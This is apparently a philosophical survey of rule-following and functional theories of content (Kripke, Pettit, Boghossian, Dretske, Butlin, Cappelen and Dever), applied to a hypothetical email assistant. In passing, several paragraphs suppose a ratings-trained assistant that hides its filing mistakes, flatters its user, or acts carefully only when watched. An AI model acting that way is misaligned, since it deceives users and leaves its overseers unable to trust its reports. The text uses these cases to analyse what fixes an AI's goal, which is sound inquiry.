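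This changes once the humanoids teach each other. A teacher and a learner assume that they are trying to identify the same thing and that both can generally recognize it. When they disagree, they conclude that something, such as distance or color blindness, has misled one of them. The simplest way to find out who was misled is to see what most others think. Pettit stresses that someone in the minority gives way because the majority is more likely to have seen the animal properly, not for the sake of harmony. In time the humanoids learn which conditions mislead people, and can sometimes identify an error without counting opinions. They are then following a rule, since they are trying to get something right and know that they may fail.

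Agreement is therefore only a guide to the shared target, and everyone can miss it at once. Pettit mentions a suggestion that human eyes have become more sensitive to violet, which would explain why the color began to appear in paintings only in the 1860s. If so, earlier generations all missed a color that was there.

In *Rules, Meaning and Intention*, Boghossian (2005) argued that an earlier version of this account lets Pettit's creatures have intentions from the start, which leaves nothing to explain. One of his examples is the rule "Answer any email immediately upon receipt!" Anyone who can intend to do this can follow the rule by acting on the intention. Likewise, if we assume that the email assistant has definite intentions, we have already assumed that it has definite goals.

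Boghossian also argued that Pettit's account is circular. Pettit had proposed that the rule someone follows is the one their inclinations fit in favorable conditions. But which conditions are favorable for applying a word depends on what the word means. People judge a large object's shape best from some distance away and its texture best from close up, so someone who doesn't know whether a word is for a shape or a texture can't tell where the speaker ought to stand.

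Boghossian's last objection is a regress. To act on the intention to answer emails when they arrive, a person has to reason that this email has just arrived, so they should answer it. In reasoning this way, they follow a rule of logic. If following a rule always requires an intention, following this one requires a second intention, which takes more reasoning to act on, and so on without end. Boghossian concluded that people must follow some rules without intending to.

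Alexander Miller made the related objection that Pettit's story presupposes the ability it is meant to explain. Pettit offers the humanoids partly as an answer. Animals have sensitization without following rules, and the humanoids only have to act as if they had a shared target, "perhaps unwittingly," by treating a disagreement as a sign that something has gone wrong. They don't have to reason their way to the idea of a shared target.

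This is a fair reply to Miller's charge, but it doesn't show what makes the shared target definite. Pettit says the pigeon believes the door is triangular or has "some equivalent property," and doesn't choose between them. If all the humanoids were sensitized to a pattern that differed from ours only in cases they never met, they would never disagree, and teaching would correct nothing. Pettit explains how a pattern becomes a standard that creatures can fall short of, but he says less about why it is one pattern rather than another.

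### Functions from selection and learning

Kripke's demands may be too strict for this remaining question. *Rule-Following II* (Reiland 2024) separates the puzzle about what a word means from the puzzle about what a mind represents. People use words intentionally, so an account of word meaning has to explain how the meaning guides them. The most basic kind of representation can't need such guidance, because acting intentionally already requires representing things. Several of Kripke's objections rely on the demand for guidance, so they don't count against theories of representation. Tyler Burge, for example, holds that in the most basic cases a mind represents an ordinary property rather than a quus-like one because evolution selected it to do so. Reiland argues only that Burge's view has to be judged on other grounds, not that it is right.

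Ruth Millikan and others have built theories of content on functions that come from selection. The function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. A heart that stops pumping has therefore failed, while a glacier that stops moving has not, because it has no such function. A cat's internal state might likewise represent birds because earlier cats with such states ate better and had more kittens. On these theories, the state can be wrong without a community or a conversation.

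Fred Dretske argued that internal states can get their content from learning within one creature's life. Suppose a bird tries some red pellets and likes them. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Learning connects that state to pecking, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. Dretske held that the state then represents the pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

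Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that labels pictures, meets them because training connected an internal pattern that occurs with pictures of pandas to the label "panda." But AlexNet has no goal, because each label is right or wrong by itself and doesn't affect which picture comes next.

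Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. A move that earns no points may still lead to a position from which the player can earn many. DQN estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and after each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the number of points just earned, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best move in the new position. Suppose DQN estimates a move's value at 4, and the move earns no points but leads to a position whose best move is worth 10. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so DQN raises its estimate. Over many games, these updates pass credit for a high score back to the moves that made it possible. According to Butlin, a system is an agent, and can have goals, if it has learned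 to produce outputs because of what they contribute over a whole episode.

Because agency on this account depends on a system's past, DQN remains an agent after its developers freeze its weights. A network that learned only to copy DQN's moves would not be an agent, even if it played exactly as well. Butlin argues that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents either, because their predictions during training don't affect the text they receive next. In 2022 he noted that developers were already adding reinforcement learning. An assistant trained on the outcomes of whole tasks has a history much more like DQN's.

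### The frog's target and the assistant's

Jerry Fodor objects to functional theories with the example of a frog that snaps at flies. If all the small, dark, flying things in its pond are flies, its ancestors did equally well by catching flies and by catching small, dark, flying things, so its history seems to fit both targets.

A defender can reply that only one of these features explains why snapping was useful. Flies kept frogs alive because they were nutritious, not because they were small and dark. This favors food as the frog's target. The drawback is that the frog then represents something it can't distinguish from a lead pellet. The reply also leaves some choices open, since being a fly and being food are both part of the explanation.

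The same reply has an awkward consequence for an assistant trained on ratings. When a user was pleased because the assistant had overlooked nothing, the well-kept inbox and the user's pleasure both help to explain why training strengthened the behavior. If the two always went together, the assistant's history may leave its target as undetermined as the frog's. But if the assistant sometimes hid a mistake and got a good rating for it, only the user's approval explains why training strengthened the hiding. A functional theorist should count such cases as evidence that the target is approval, and could look for them in the training records before the assistant did anything wrong after deployment.

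The answer also depends on whose purposes determine a machine's function. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, list three possibilities without choosing between them: what the designers intended, what helps the system itself to survive, and what the person and the system are for as a pair. The email assistant's designers intended it to help users, but it may stay in service because it gets good ratings. An assistant that flatters its user is therefore malfunctioning if the designers' intentions determine its function, but may be working perfectly if survival does.

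### What retraining changes

Cappelen and Dever describe a bank's program that learns to predict which borrowers will default. Its developers then notice that some mistakes cost more than others, so they start scoring it by how much money its mistakes lose. To use invented numbers, the old version might wrongly approve one $200,000 loan and the new version five $2,000 loans. The new version makes five times as many mistakes about defaults. But Cappelen and Dever suggest that it has become a detector of costly defaults, in which case missing a small default no longer counts as a mistake.

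The email assistant's goal could change in the same way if its developer began to train it on ratings. Hiding a misfiled letter, which was a failure under the old goal, may be a success under the new one. This would be replacement, and the assistant, like Oscar on Twin Earth, might have no way to notice. If earlier training never separated an empty list from a list with nothing overlooked, and new feedback does, the goal instead becomes more definite in one of the two directions that already fitted it. This is constitutive narrowing, and it works only from then on. If the assistant's function on Tuesday depended on its training up to Tuesday, no later feedback can make that day's filing of the bank's letter correct or mistaken.

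Cappelen and Dever give a reason not to infer the program's new content from its score. In the last stage of their story, the developers score the program by the bank's overall financial health. We could say that it now looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances. But a human adviser who gave that answer would seem to be withholding something, because we wanted to know which features of an application he looks for, and the bank's health is his reason for looking for them. By the same argument, an assistant whose developers rewarded it only for giving users what they wanted might still be looking for something narrower, such as letters from people the user has answered before.

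On a functional theory, a clarification that stays in the conversation matters much less, because it doesn't change the trained network, but it still has some effect. A thermostat's function is to hold a room at whatever temperature someone has set, so turning the dial changes the target without changing the function. Similarly, if training gave the assistant the function of carrying out instructions, "leave anything that only I can decide at the top" makes the content of the task goal more definite without changing the standing goal.

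Developers can also change what a deployed assistant is for without further training. If they run two versions and keep the one with better ratings, they have selected it for its effects, as a breeder selects a dog. A functional theorist could count that choice as part of the surviving version's history.

### Where the accounts disagree about the inbox assistant

The table applies the accounts to three things that happen to the assistant. The accounts' proponents did not discuss such cases, though Butlin discusses copying in general.

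| Event | Kripke's skeptical solution | Pettit's account | Functional theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user explains in the chat which letters to leave at the top | People may say that it understands "clear" if it goes on as they would | It matters if the assistant treats its earlier filing as a mistake about a shared target | The task goal becomes more definite, and the standing goal stays the same |
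| The developer retrains it on ratings, and its conduct looks the same | People have no reason to describe it differently | Nobody has disagreed, so nobody has learned of an error | It may have a new standing goal |
| Another company trains a network to copy its outputs | The copy has the same standing as the original | The copy has the same target if it treats disagreement the same way | On Butlin's view the copy is not an agent |

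Pettit's condition is the hardest to check. Suppose the user says that the bank's letter should have stayed at the top. An assistant that takes this as a sign of error has a reason to find out what misled it. It might discover that it read only the first page, and then reopen other letters it had filed after reading one page. It would sometimes suspect that the user had been misled instead, and point out that the phone's preview cuts off the line asking for a signature. An assistant that takes the remark as a new order has no reason to investigate, and can just leave such letters at the top from now on. An assistant that aims at approval might imitate the one that looks for errors whenever the user is watching.

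Two features of Pettit's account limit how far it applies here. He describes rule-following as conscious, at least when someone actively tries to get a case right, so a reader who doubts that AI systems are conscious can deny that the account applies to them. The account also works best where other people can help settle a dispute. If two parties disagree about whether a letter from the bank needs a signature, any careful reader could say which of them missed the line asking for one. But a majority of other users would be poor judges of what this user wants from an inbox.

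Kripke's account, by contrast, has the advantage of applying to any system that people are willing to treat as one of themselves, whatever is going on inside it. But people may disagree about whether to do so. A user who has relied on the assistant for a year may say that it knows what "clear" means, while an engineer who has read its logs may refuse to say so. On Kripke's account, there is no further fact that would settle their disagreement, though they can still disagree about how the assistant will sort next week's mail.

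Functional theories differ most from the other two on silent retraining. On a functional theory, the assistant's goal can change overnight while everything it does looks the same. That seems right if the new training would lead it to hide a mistake next month. It is harder to accept if the assistant would never act differently in any situation, because the change in its goal would then consist only of a change in its training history.

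The copied network is the purest case of this difficulty. Butlin accepts that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent, so he would presumably say the same of Ludwig's castaway Robin. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to prefer an account based on what a system does now. The dispute changes little about testing for the company that sells the copy. If the original hides misfiled letters, a faithful copy will hide them too, whether or not it has a goal.
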